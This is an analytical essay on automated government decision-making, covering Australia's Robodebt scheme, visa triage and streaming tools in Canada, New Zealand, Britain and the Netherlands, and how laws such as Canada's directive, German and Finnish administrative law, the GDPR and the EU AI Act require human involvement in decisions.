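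Averaging a year's income across fortnights works only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings aren't steady. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on the benefit.

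Officials had previously used mismatches between tax and welfare records to choose about 20,000 files a year for a compliance officer to examine. By the run-up to Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Beach records that, in all, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts.

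In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person had actually earned each fortnight. The Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Tribunal members later rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued.

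The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Albanese quoted in his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also found that the automation used at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The Commonwealth Ombudsman later quoted that finding in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an investigation of automated benefit cancellations. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that those cancellations were also unlawful.

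Human checks could have prevented the harm of Robodebt only if managers had let officers question income averaging or look for payslips. An officer ordered to apply the formula would have signed the same unlawful debts. The money recovered averaged about A$1,970 per person, and every debt based only on averaging lacked a legal basis. At A$50 a check, an officer free to question those debts would have more than covered the cost by stopping one in thirty. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence against issuing adverse decisions without examining the facts, but weaker evidence that adding a human reviewer would have been enough.

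The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear route to review, plain explanations, rules that independent experts can inspect, and a body to monitor and audit the decisions. It did not recommend a ban on automated adverse decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, some only in principle. In *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech complains that the automation reforms had still not become law three years later.

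A first settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 Beach approved a second, worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Documents uncovered by the inquiry had supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package containing the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion.

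Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments from October 2026 to March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

### Objections to the rule

One objection is that human refusals are inconsistent too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of asylum decisions in the United States, found that Colombians in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. In New Zealand, Dalley told RNZ that the immigration tribunal overturns more than a third of the residence refusals that reach it. That rate isn't reassuring, but it doesn't mean that a third of all refusals are wrong, because people with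 a good case are more likely to appeal.

Although these findings are a good reason to distrust officers, they do little to justify trusting software. A model trained on the two Miami judges' decisions would be consistent but would repeat their mistakes. A bad rule can also affect hundreds of thousands of people, as averaging did, while a harsh judge harms the people on her own list. The objection still weakens the case for banning automated refusal, because a judge who refuses nearly everyone will catch very few wrongful refusals.

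Automated approval may also favour people who resemble past successful applicants. Canada's model does this by design, since its rules come from earlier approvals. A first-time traveller from a country that sends few visitors may be just as likely to go home as a frequent traveller, but she has to satisfy an officer, who might wrongly refuse her.

Automated approval leaves applicants who still need an officer's decision no worse off only if the agency keeps its officers, who then have more time for those cases. When New Zealand's Cabinet approved its NZ$336 million visa technology programme in 2025, it expected some of the savings to come from staff cuts. Agencies can reduce the unfairness by basing approval rules on policy criteria instead of past decisions. Melville took that approach to work visas, ruling out data analytics in automated decisions. Academics had warned, according to RNZ,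 that automation could build human bias into decisions or influence staff through profiling.

Wrongful grants also do harm, and not only to the government. News Wire's *Immigration New Zealand approved 6,766 employers to hire migrants this year* (2026), which summarises an RNZ report, reports that software approved 39% of this year's employer accreditations without staff checking them. Accreditation lets a business recruit on a work visa that has been linked to the exploitation of migrants. One bad employer can mistreat many workers, so *L* may be far higher than for a single tourist. Immigration New Zealand says it has automated these decisions for about two years. This appears to conflict with Bishop's statement in March 2025 that it had no end-to-end automated decisions, unless she meant only visas.

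Immigration New Zealand defends the practice by pointing out that these are low-risk employers, many renewing an accreditation, and that staff review about 2,500 accredited employers a year. Singh puts the total above 27,000, so most go a year without a review. But later checks can at least find some bad approvals.

*Rogue immigration system approved visas*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that a fault in ADEPT led it to approve 32 visitor visas over three years without the manual assessment. Twenty of the visa holders travelled to New Zealand, with no adverse outcome noted. After reviewing all 32 cases, the agency reopened six that had high risk factors, and staff recommended declining one.

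One error in 32 is about 3%, though the sample is far too small for a reliable estimate. At that rate, with a loss of $2,000 per wrongful grant, a $50 check would save money if officers caught more than 80% of the errors. These applications were also approved because of a fault, not because a rule had identified them as safe. Checking is easier to justify when an agency extends automated approval to people it knows little about than when it limits approval to applicants with a good travel record.

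## Which laws require a human decision, and for which cases?

Immigration agencies in Canada and New Zealand seem to have chosen to let only officers refuse applications. When a law or court does require a human decision, the requirement often depends on something other than refusal, such as how much harm the decision could do, whether it involves discretion, or what a database check finds. The strictest rules in European data protection law, by contrast, apply only when no human has taken a real part in the decision.

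| Trigger | Rule | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Makes the final decision if the system's impact rating is level III or IV |
| Discretion | Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act | Decides whenever the law leaves the agency a choice or a margin of judgement |
| Discretion | Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023 | Assesses any point that needs case-by-case consideration |
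| Outcome | ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa | Handles the application if a check produces a hit |
| Outcome | EU Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data (C-817/19) | Reviews every match before the authorities act on it |
| Outcome | WISeR, a trial in the US Medicare programme | Makes every denial, and must be a licensed clinician |
| Absence of a human | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Takes a real part in any significant decision, unless an exception applies |
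| Absence of a human | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Looks at an automated decision again if the person affected asks |

These tests can give opposite results. Canada's directive would let the software, at its current rating, refuse the retired teacher from Nairobi, but the German test would probably not let software approve her.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. Before a department puts an automated system into service, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV covers decisions with very high impacts that are often irreversible.

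At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the department must build specific points for human intervention into the process. Level III systems need approval from the head of the department, and level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. These requirements give a department that wants to move quickly a reason to prefer a level II rating.

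The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how it manages the risk, worth up to 77. A risk score from 26% to 50% of the maximum is level II, and one from 51% to 75% is level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk, it deducts 15% from its risk score.

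That discount can remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose a system scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which would put it at level III. If the department earns 62 points for managing the risk, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to level II. The department can earn those points through consultation, good data, audit trails and a process for challenging decisions, none of which ensures that a person reads the applicant's file.

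The score also depends on the data a system uses, not just on potential harm to the applicant. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A system can therefore move up a level because it draws on sensitive records from several sources, even if its mistakes would do no more harm.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for those amendments, still required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It added that people at those levels must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Under the draft, people at levels I and II must take part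 in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The May 2026 guide to the questionnaire confirms that the extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level.

### Does the directive require Canada's refusal bar?

In a December 2023 reply to a parliamentary question, IRCC listed seven published impact assessments, all at level II, including those for the visitor visa triage system, the fraud-pattern tool and the Ukraine programme. The directive allows level II systems to make decisions without a human, so it doesn't require officers to make refusals in the cases these systems handle.

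Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) doesn't require a human decision for refusals either, since section 186.1 permits automated decisions and makes no exception for refusals. Parliament added the section's wording on automated systems in 2015 "for greater certainty", a phrase drafters use to confirm what the law already allows. Courts could still strike down an automated refusal that ignored an applicant's evidence, but their objection would be to that decision, not to automated refusals in general.

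IRCC's own descriptions also suggest that the bar is a policy choice. *Using technology responsibly* describes the department's approach as designed to "align with or exceed" federal best practices, including the directive. The policy playbook IRCC wrote for its staff includes the guiding principle that humans, not computer systems, are responsible for decisions.

But the level II ratings depend partly on the bar on automated refusal. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that approve eligibility for some people applying for work permits from inside Canada. The department answered that the stakes were very high, that the programme attracted intense scrutiny or frequent litigation, and that the system made assessments requiring judgement or discretion. Yet it expected "little to no impact" on applicants' rights, dignity, health or economic interests. It reasoned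 that the tools could only approve people, so they did not themselves cause any negative effects.

If IRCC let these tools refuse applicants, it could no longer give that answer. The directive requires a department to update its assessment when a system's functions change, and the new score might reach level III, where a human must make the final decision. The ban on automated refusals is still departmental policy, but if IRCC dropped it, the department couldn't keep the old rating without redoing the assessment.

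A tool that refused people might not reach level III. IRCC describes the impact of a work permit refusal as reversible, because applicants have 90 days to reapply, can go to the Federal Court and often succeed after an earlier refusal. A department that gave the same answers for an automated refusal system might keep it at level II. The directive therefore protects people less against automated refusals than its upper levels suggest.

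The department's reasoning also assumes that sorting applications has no effect on the people the tools don't approve. Work permit officers receive a spreadsheet showing each application's triage result, and IRCC relies on neutral presentation and training to keep that result from swaying them. If it does sway them, some of the harm from a wrongful refusal should count toward the tool's impact score, even though an officer made the decision.

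The directive does have a separate rule for explaining refusals. From level II upwards, a department must give the client a meaningful explanation of any decision that denies a benefit or service, including the system's role in it. The 2024 draft would also require the department to explain how officers used the system's output. On this reading, IRCC should tell refused visitors if their applications went through triage, but many refused applicants say they can't tell whether software sorted their file. In its 2023 reply, IRCC reported that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect compliance score in a federal management review.

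The directive is internal government policy, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks it. It also has large gaps. For example, the Government of Canada's scope guide excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well as collecting taxes. Tao recommends writing procedural protections into the immigration statute. This would give applicants a stronger legal basis for challenging decisions in court, and a department couldn't change the rules on its own.

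### Germany and Finland: does the case involve discretion?

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an official may revoke a permit but doesn't have to. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether a condition is met, and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent.

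German embassies fall outside the Act, but its test is easy to apply to the teacher's case. A Canadian officer who finds every condition met must issue her visa, so the officer has no *Ermessen*. But predicting whether she will go home requires judgment. EU visa law has a similar structure. In *Koushkaki*, a 2013 case about an Iranian man whom the German embassy in Tehran had refused a visa, the Court of Justice held that authorities may refuse a visa only on the listed grounds, but have wide discretion in judging whether one of those grounds applies.

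If predicting a visitor's return involves that kind of latitude, the German test rules out automated approval as well as automated refusal. Under that test, Canada would have to end its automated Tier 1 approvals. Protecting officers' judgement would then make all applicants wait longer, including those the system would have approved.

The argument for the German approach is that software can't really exercise discretion, because somebody has fixed its choices in advance. In legal terms, an official "fetters" discretion by treating a policy, rule or tool as binding when the law requires individual judgement. Automated approval under a discretionary power arguably fetters discretion too, but in the applicant's favour.

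A test based on discretion doesn't help when software applies a clear rule to incomplete facts, as Australia's system did when it cancelled Mr D's bridging visa. If the rule left nothing for an officer to weigh, the German test would have allowed the cancellation, provided that another law authorised the automation. Section 24 of the same German Act partly addresses this problem by requiring an authority that uses automatic processing to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the software would miss.

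German lawmakers have also set a different test for welfare and tax decisions. An authority may automate these decisions as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. This allows more automation than section 35a, but somebody has to design a filter that recognises unusual cases. If the person affected doesn't know what counts as unusual, she may not mention the relevant facts.

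Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, after its parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. An agency may now automate a decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already assessed the parts that do. Officials must write the decision rules in advance, so a system can't revise them as it learns.

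This allows an official to make the judgement and software to finish the case. Canada's Tier 1 is nearly the reverse, since software decides eligibility, which involves the harder judgement, and an officer finishes the case.

The Finnish law also treats approvals and refusals differently, as Canada does, but it doesn't ban automated refusal. An agency may automate a decision about an individual only if she can ask the agency to reconsider it. This condition doesn't apply when the decision gives her what she asked for.

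### ETIAS, passenger data and Medicare: what did the check find?

ETIAS, which the EU created by regulation in 2018, comes closer to Canada's bar on automated refusal. The system compares each application with EU and international databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no hits, it issues the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff in a central unit check whether the record concerns the applicant. They pass confirmed or doubtful cases to officials in a member state, who decide the application.

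Those officials don't always have discretion. If an alert bans the applicant from entering the Schengen area and the record is hers, they must refuse. The human check protects her against mistaken identity, but they can't weigh her reasons for travelling. ETIAS therefore requires a human in cases that the German test might leave to software.

Risk indicators require more judgement. They combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, occupation and place of residence, based on patterns among earlier travellers. An applicant can match one without having done anything wrong. The regulation therefore forbids officials to decide automatically because of a match and requires them to assess the individual's risk in every case. Unlike Canada's strong form of the bar, it still allows the software to flag an applicant to officials as resembling a risky group.

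A Belgian human rights group challenged rules under which police units search airline booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the EU directive behind those rules but interpreted it narrowly. A person must review every match individually, and authorities may not make a decision that harms a passenger based solely on automated processing.

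The judges had good evidence that the matches were unreliable. According to European Commission figures they cited, reviewers had rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019. At that error rate, if a false match costs the passenger $2,000 and a review costs $50, the review pays for itself even if the reviewer catches only 3% of the false matches.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human involvement. It was concerned that nobody might be able to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the result. Having an official present is not enough to comply, because the Court also required clear criteria for the human review and told authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion over the automated result where appropriate.

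In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI and clinical staff to review requests for certain procedures, such as some knee operations, before Medicare pays. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet the coverage rules.

This resembles the weaker form of Canada's bar, since software can still point the clinician towards a denial. The companies also earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for unsuitable care, although their pay depends partly on quality measures. A clinician may be better than software at recognising an unusual patient, but requiring her review doesn't remove the financial incentive to deny care, because her employer can profit from denials.

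### The GDPR: has a human decided at all?

EU law has restricted automated decisions since the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the GDPR expanded people's protection (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU AI Act and GDPR*, 2025). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A visa refusal clearly qualifies, and an approval also has legal effects, though applicants are unlikely to object to one.

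Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Governments will normally have to rely on a law, which can set its own safeguards.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if an official takes a real part in the decision, even if she relies partly on a score. In an analysis of EU case law, De Cooman identifies a long-running dispute over whether nominal human control is enough to avoid Article 22 or the control has to be effective. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) takes the stricter view in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, repeating European guidance that an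 organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

A case about credit scores removed another way to avoid the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a low score, and a lender turned the applicant down. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and cited trade secrecy. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had.

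In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the lender couldn't explain to the applicant how the score was calculated, because it wouldn't know, and the agency that calculated it wouldn't have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

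The same reasoning could apply to a visa office that buys risk scores from an outside company and refuses nearly everyone with a bad score. Its application is less clear when one ministry both produces the score and makes the decision, since the ministry can't claim that another body holds the explanation. The Court also didn't say how often officials must follow a score before they count as drawing on it strongly. Canada's hardest tier would be a doubtful case even if EU law applied, since officers had apparently approved most similar applications in the past.

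### Britain's version

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act's data protection provisions are all in force, according to *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Article 22B keeps tight limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Otherwise, organisations have much more freedom to automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers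 make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for these regulations.

British law therefore has no general bar on automated refusal. A person refused by software can ask for a human to review the case. As with New Zealand's automated welfare decisions, this corrects only the mistakes that people contest, and it depends on people knowing that they can contest them.

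The ICO's guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. If the involvement is meaningful, the right to request intervention under Article 22C does not apply.

Data protection law can give more protection to a person refused by software alone than to one refused after a brief human review. Suppose a benefits office refuses both Anna and Ben. Software alone rejected Anna's claim, so she has a right to have a human look at it. The only difference in Ben's case is that an official read a risk score and spent a few minutes on his file before refusing him. If those minutes count as meaningful involvement, Ben gets none of the Article 22C safeguards. He may still have an ordinary right of appeal, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from London's local government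 innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other laws often require review and transparency.

An agency can therefore reduce its duties by putting a person in the process, and at least initially it has to judge for itself whether that person's role is meaningful. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

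### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps authorities examine visa, asylum and residence applications, and AI that they use to assess eligibility for public benefits. Because the list covers systems that merely assist an official, having an officer make the final decision does not by itself exempt an agency from the Act.

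Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a human to make every decision, so an agency could in principle let a high-risk system decide cases by itself under human supervision, if other laws allowed this.

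Article 14 also refers explicitly to automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Suppliers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too heavily on a system's output, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for a human decision. But the duty concerns awareness, and a tired officer who knows about automation bias may still accept a bad recommendation. The article doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

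For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for migration, border control, asylum and law enforcement if they consider it disproportionate, though these areas involve some of the people who would find a mistaken match hardest to challenge.

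The EU AI Act lets a supplier treat a system on its high-risk list as not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, doesn't materially influence the outcome, and doesn't profile people. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. IRCC built its two work permit tools without machine learning, so they would probably fall outside the Act, although Canada's directive covers them.

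The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for visa and benefit systems through an amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026). Until then, European applicants must rely mainly on data protection law and the rules for particular systems, such as ETIAS.

### Human review as an exemption

In the United States, the argument is over which AI counts as "high-impact". Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with such AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services.

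Under the memorandum, a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But some agencies have cited human review as a reason not to label a tool high-impact, arguing that it can't be a principal basis for a decision that a person makes. Critics reply that an official can sign a refusal based almost entirely on the tool's score.

The critics have the better reading of the memorandum, though the agencies will sometimes be right about a particular tool. If software only sorts applications by date and an officer then reads each file, its output is hardly a principal basis for the decision. But an agency needs to show how officers use the output, because saying that a person reviews it doesn't establish whether that person ever disagrees with it. Each agency also makes the initial determination about its own systems, so it benefits from accepting weak evidence of how officers use them.

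Palmiotto notes that governments elsewhere similarly defend tools such as Britain's former visa algorithm by pointing out that the software doesn't make the final decision. She contrasts this defence with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the risk-scoring system didn't make the final decision either. Thousands of families still fell into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. The software wasn't the only cause, but having an official formally responsible for the decisions did little to protect those families.

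Canada's directive avoids this problem in principle. According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers software that gives officers a score, summarises an applicant's information, recommends an outcome or sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. A department that adds an officer must still assess the system, test it for bias and explain refusals, so it has less reason to add one merely for show.

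The drawback is that departments must assess many tools that may do little harm. That seems reasonable for visa systems, where one model can sort hundreds of thousands of applications and an assessment costs little per applicant. It could be excessive for a small programme that would use a tool only to summarise a few dozen files a year.

Canadian practice may be narrower than the federal guide. In its list of technologies, IRCC says a tool doesn't need an impact assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. It therefore marks assessments as "not required" for several tools that assign applications to officers, including the one for study permits. But under the guide, the directive can cover a system that relies on rules people wrote using their own experience and judgement, and officers wrote the study permit rules. IRCC may be right if those rules use only plain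 facts that need no interpretation, but in the list it says only that they use "file properties".

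## How can a tool affect refusals it never recommends?

Software whose output never refers to refusal can still affect who gets refused, by changing what an officer expects of an application, how long she spends on it, what she notices and how much work it takes her to depart from the software's output. IRCC exempts tools from impact assessments if they neither make nor recommend decisions, which is reasonable only if such tools have little effect on who gets refused.

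### What automated approval leaves behind

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 visa applications, and officers who reviewed all of them properly would refuse 3,000. Software approves 4,000 of the easiest, including 40 that an officer should have refused. The other 6,000 go to officers and include the remaining 2,960 that should be refused. The expected refusal rate for the applications officers review has therefore risen from 30% to 49%, even though the applications themselves haven't changed.

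If *r* is the share of all applicants who don't qualify, *a* the share that software approves and *e* the share of those approvals that are mistakes, the refusal rate to expect among the rest is

(*r* − *a* × *e*) / (1 − *a*)

In the example, that rate is (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.01) / 0.60, or 0.493. It rises as the software approves more people. If the software approved 6,000 with the same 1% error rate, about 74% of the remaining applicants would not qualify.

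Real refusal rates can shift just as much. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017), then Britain's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported figures for two months of visit visa decisions by a Home Office centre in Croydon, south London. Officers there decided every application themselves and refused about 19%. If software had approved the 13,560 applications it rated low risk, the refusal rate among the other 10,083 would have been about 40%.

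A manager can reasonably use a figure like this to plan staffing and to see that a jump from 30% to 49% after automation doesn't mean her officers have become harsher. An officer deciding a single application usually shouldn't use it, because the software has already sorted people by facts that the officer is about to read.

Suppose the retired teacher from Nairobi missed automated approval because she has never travelled abroad, which the officer can also see in her file. Suppose the file as a whole, including the lack of travel, is twice as typical of people who qualify as of people who don't. Starting from the 30% rate for all applicants, the chance that the teacher doesn't qualify falls to about 18%. An officer who starts from 49% and then weighs the whole file arrives at 33%, because this counts the lack of travel twice. Officers don't do this arithmetic, but anyone who opens a file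 expecting to refuse it can make the same mistake.

Software trained on thousands of past decisions may detect a pattern that officers would miss, which would justify giving some weight to a tool built to find weak applications. But a tool built only to find very strong applications provides much less information about the rest. Its failure to approve the teacher means that she isn't in a group whose members nearly always get visas, and many people who qualify aren't in that group either.

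The inference is sounder when the software had information that the officer lacks, such as a record of an overstay in another database. But if the officer can't see the record, she can't tell whether the overstay was serious or whether the record is even about the right person, and the applicant can't respond to it. If she relied on the missing approval, she would be refusing someone for a reason that neither she nor the applicant knows.

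Prejudgement of this kind would be hard to detect from the agency's statistics. If lower expectations led officers to refuse 5% of the 3,040 qualified people in the remaining group, 152 people would wrongly be denied visas. The group's refusal rate would rise only from 49% to 52%, which a manager could easily attribute to a weaker batch of applications. Canadian officers can usually work out which files the software didn't approve, although IRCC hides the tiers from them.

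### Britain's red, amber and green ratings

From 2015 to August 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that put each visa application through a series of yes-or-no questions and rated it Green for low risk, Amber for medium or Red for high. Officers could refuse a Green application or grant a Red one, but the rating determined how fast managers expected them to work, as Bolt recorded for visit visas in Croydon.

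| Rating | Daily target per officer | Minutes per decision | Applications, January–February 2017 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

The minutes per decision are calculated for a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no other work. The Istanbul centre had similar targets, plus a "Super Green" rating for applications that junior staff could decide at 100 a day. At its busiest, in November 2016, Istanbul averaged 137 decisions per officer per day, or just over three minutes each.

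Amber and Red applications also got extra checks, which could include verifying documents, telephoning the applicant's employer and interviewing the person in Britain who had invited her. Staff in Croydon told inspectors that temporarily deleting one question had turned some normally Green cases Amber. Deleting a question could therefore lead staff to telephone an applicant's employer when they otherwise might not have.

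Extra checks can help an applicant, since her employer may confirm that she has a job to go back to, but they also turn up more reasons to refuse. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 200 in each group don't qualify. Officers check the first group intensively and catch 160 of the 200, but check the second group briefly and catch only 60. The refusal rates are 16% and 6%, although both groups have the same share of unqualified applicants and every refusal is correct. If intensive checking also made officers more suspicious of harmless irregularities, the gap would be wider and some of the refusals would be wrong.

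Bolt warned that the rating could become "a de facto decision-making tool". He was concerned that confirmation bias might lead an officer to unconsciously look for evidence that supported the rating and neglect evidence against it. Tight daily targets could make this worse, as could the system for checking officers' work, which concentrated on decisions that went against the rating. An officer who granted a visa to a Red applicant could expect a manager to look at the decision, but managers didn't have to review a refusal except as part of general quality checks.

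Managers insisted that the software's initial rating was only an indicator of risk, but when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend them. This is the most worrying evidence in the inspection, because those managers were responsible for catching mistakes.

But the same inspection shows that officers often departed from the colours. They granted visas to nearly half of the Red visitors. Among people applying to settle in Britain, they granted 72% of Red applications and 62.5% of Amber ones, the reverse of what the ratings predicted. So the tool wasn't deciding every case. It is harder to tell whether it led officers to refuse some borderline visitors, because a tool that identified risk well and one that biased officers towards refusal would both produce a high refusal rate for Red. The files that inspectors sampled on site didn't settle this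 either. In 18 of the 99 visitor refusals sampled, inspectors couldn't confirm from the documents on file that the decision was reasonable.

Bolt returned to the tool in a later inspection, completed in September 2019. EIN, an immigration law information service, reported his view that officers did not automatically refuse Red applications, but that it was less clear whether they assessed Green ones on their merits. In *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, ICIBI urged the Home Office to "demystify" the tool. The Home Office objected that people could exploit the details. In a response published by ICIBI, Bolt accepted that this was a legitimate worry.

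The details the Home Office kept confidential included its use of nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, brought a court challenge. According to Relocate Magazine, government lawyers admitted during the case that the department kept a secret list of "suspect" nationalities, and that people with those nationalities automatically received a Red rating. The campaigners argued that this was racial discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. According to Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), these people faced more scrutiny, more scepticism and longer waits, and were much more likely to be refused.

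No court ruled on the argument. The home secretary, Priti Patel, suspended the tool from August 7, 2020 "pending a redesign of the process", the journalist Ross Kelly reported. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* examined the tool's interim replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution. Sorting by complexity may be more neutral than sorting by risk, depending on what makes a case complex and whether officers take "complex" to mean doubtful.

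### Dutch visa profiling

The Dutch foreign ministry has kept its system, which uses software to advise officials whether to examine a short-stay Schengen visa application briefly or intensively. An investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism collective, and the newspaper NRC found that the ministry had profiled millions of applicants since 2015, using variables such as nationality, gender and age. Applicants with high risk scores went into an "intensive track" that could involve extensive investigation and delay.

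People in the brief track get visas much more often, according to NL Times. The newspaper also reported that the foreign ministry's own data protection officer, Niels Westerlaken, had urged the ministry to stop profiling applicants immediately because the practice could quickly lead to discrimination. The national data protection authority then summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023).

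The ministry defends the tool in *Information Supported Decision*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. It says the software's advice is "never a ground for refusing a visa" and concludes that the software therefore has minimal impact. It adds that officials can't look up all the relevant information by hand, and that using data makes the process more objective than relying on an official's judgement alone.

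The claim about objectivity has some merit. An official relying on hunches might single out the same nationalities less consistently and leave no record of it. But the conclusion that the impact is minimal doesn't follow. In the example of the two countries, officials refused nobody for being in the intensive group, yet that group still had nearly three times as many refusals. Delay alone can also harm an applicant by making her miss a wedding or funeral.

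As a precaution, the ministry compares final decisions with the software's advice to see whether officials are following it blindly. This should catch an official who refuses everyone in the intensive track. It is less useful when an official studies a file intensively, finds a genuine gap in the paperwork and refuses for that reason alone. She has made her own decision, but she would never have found the gap in a brief review.

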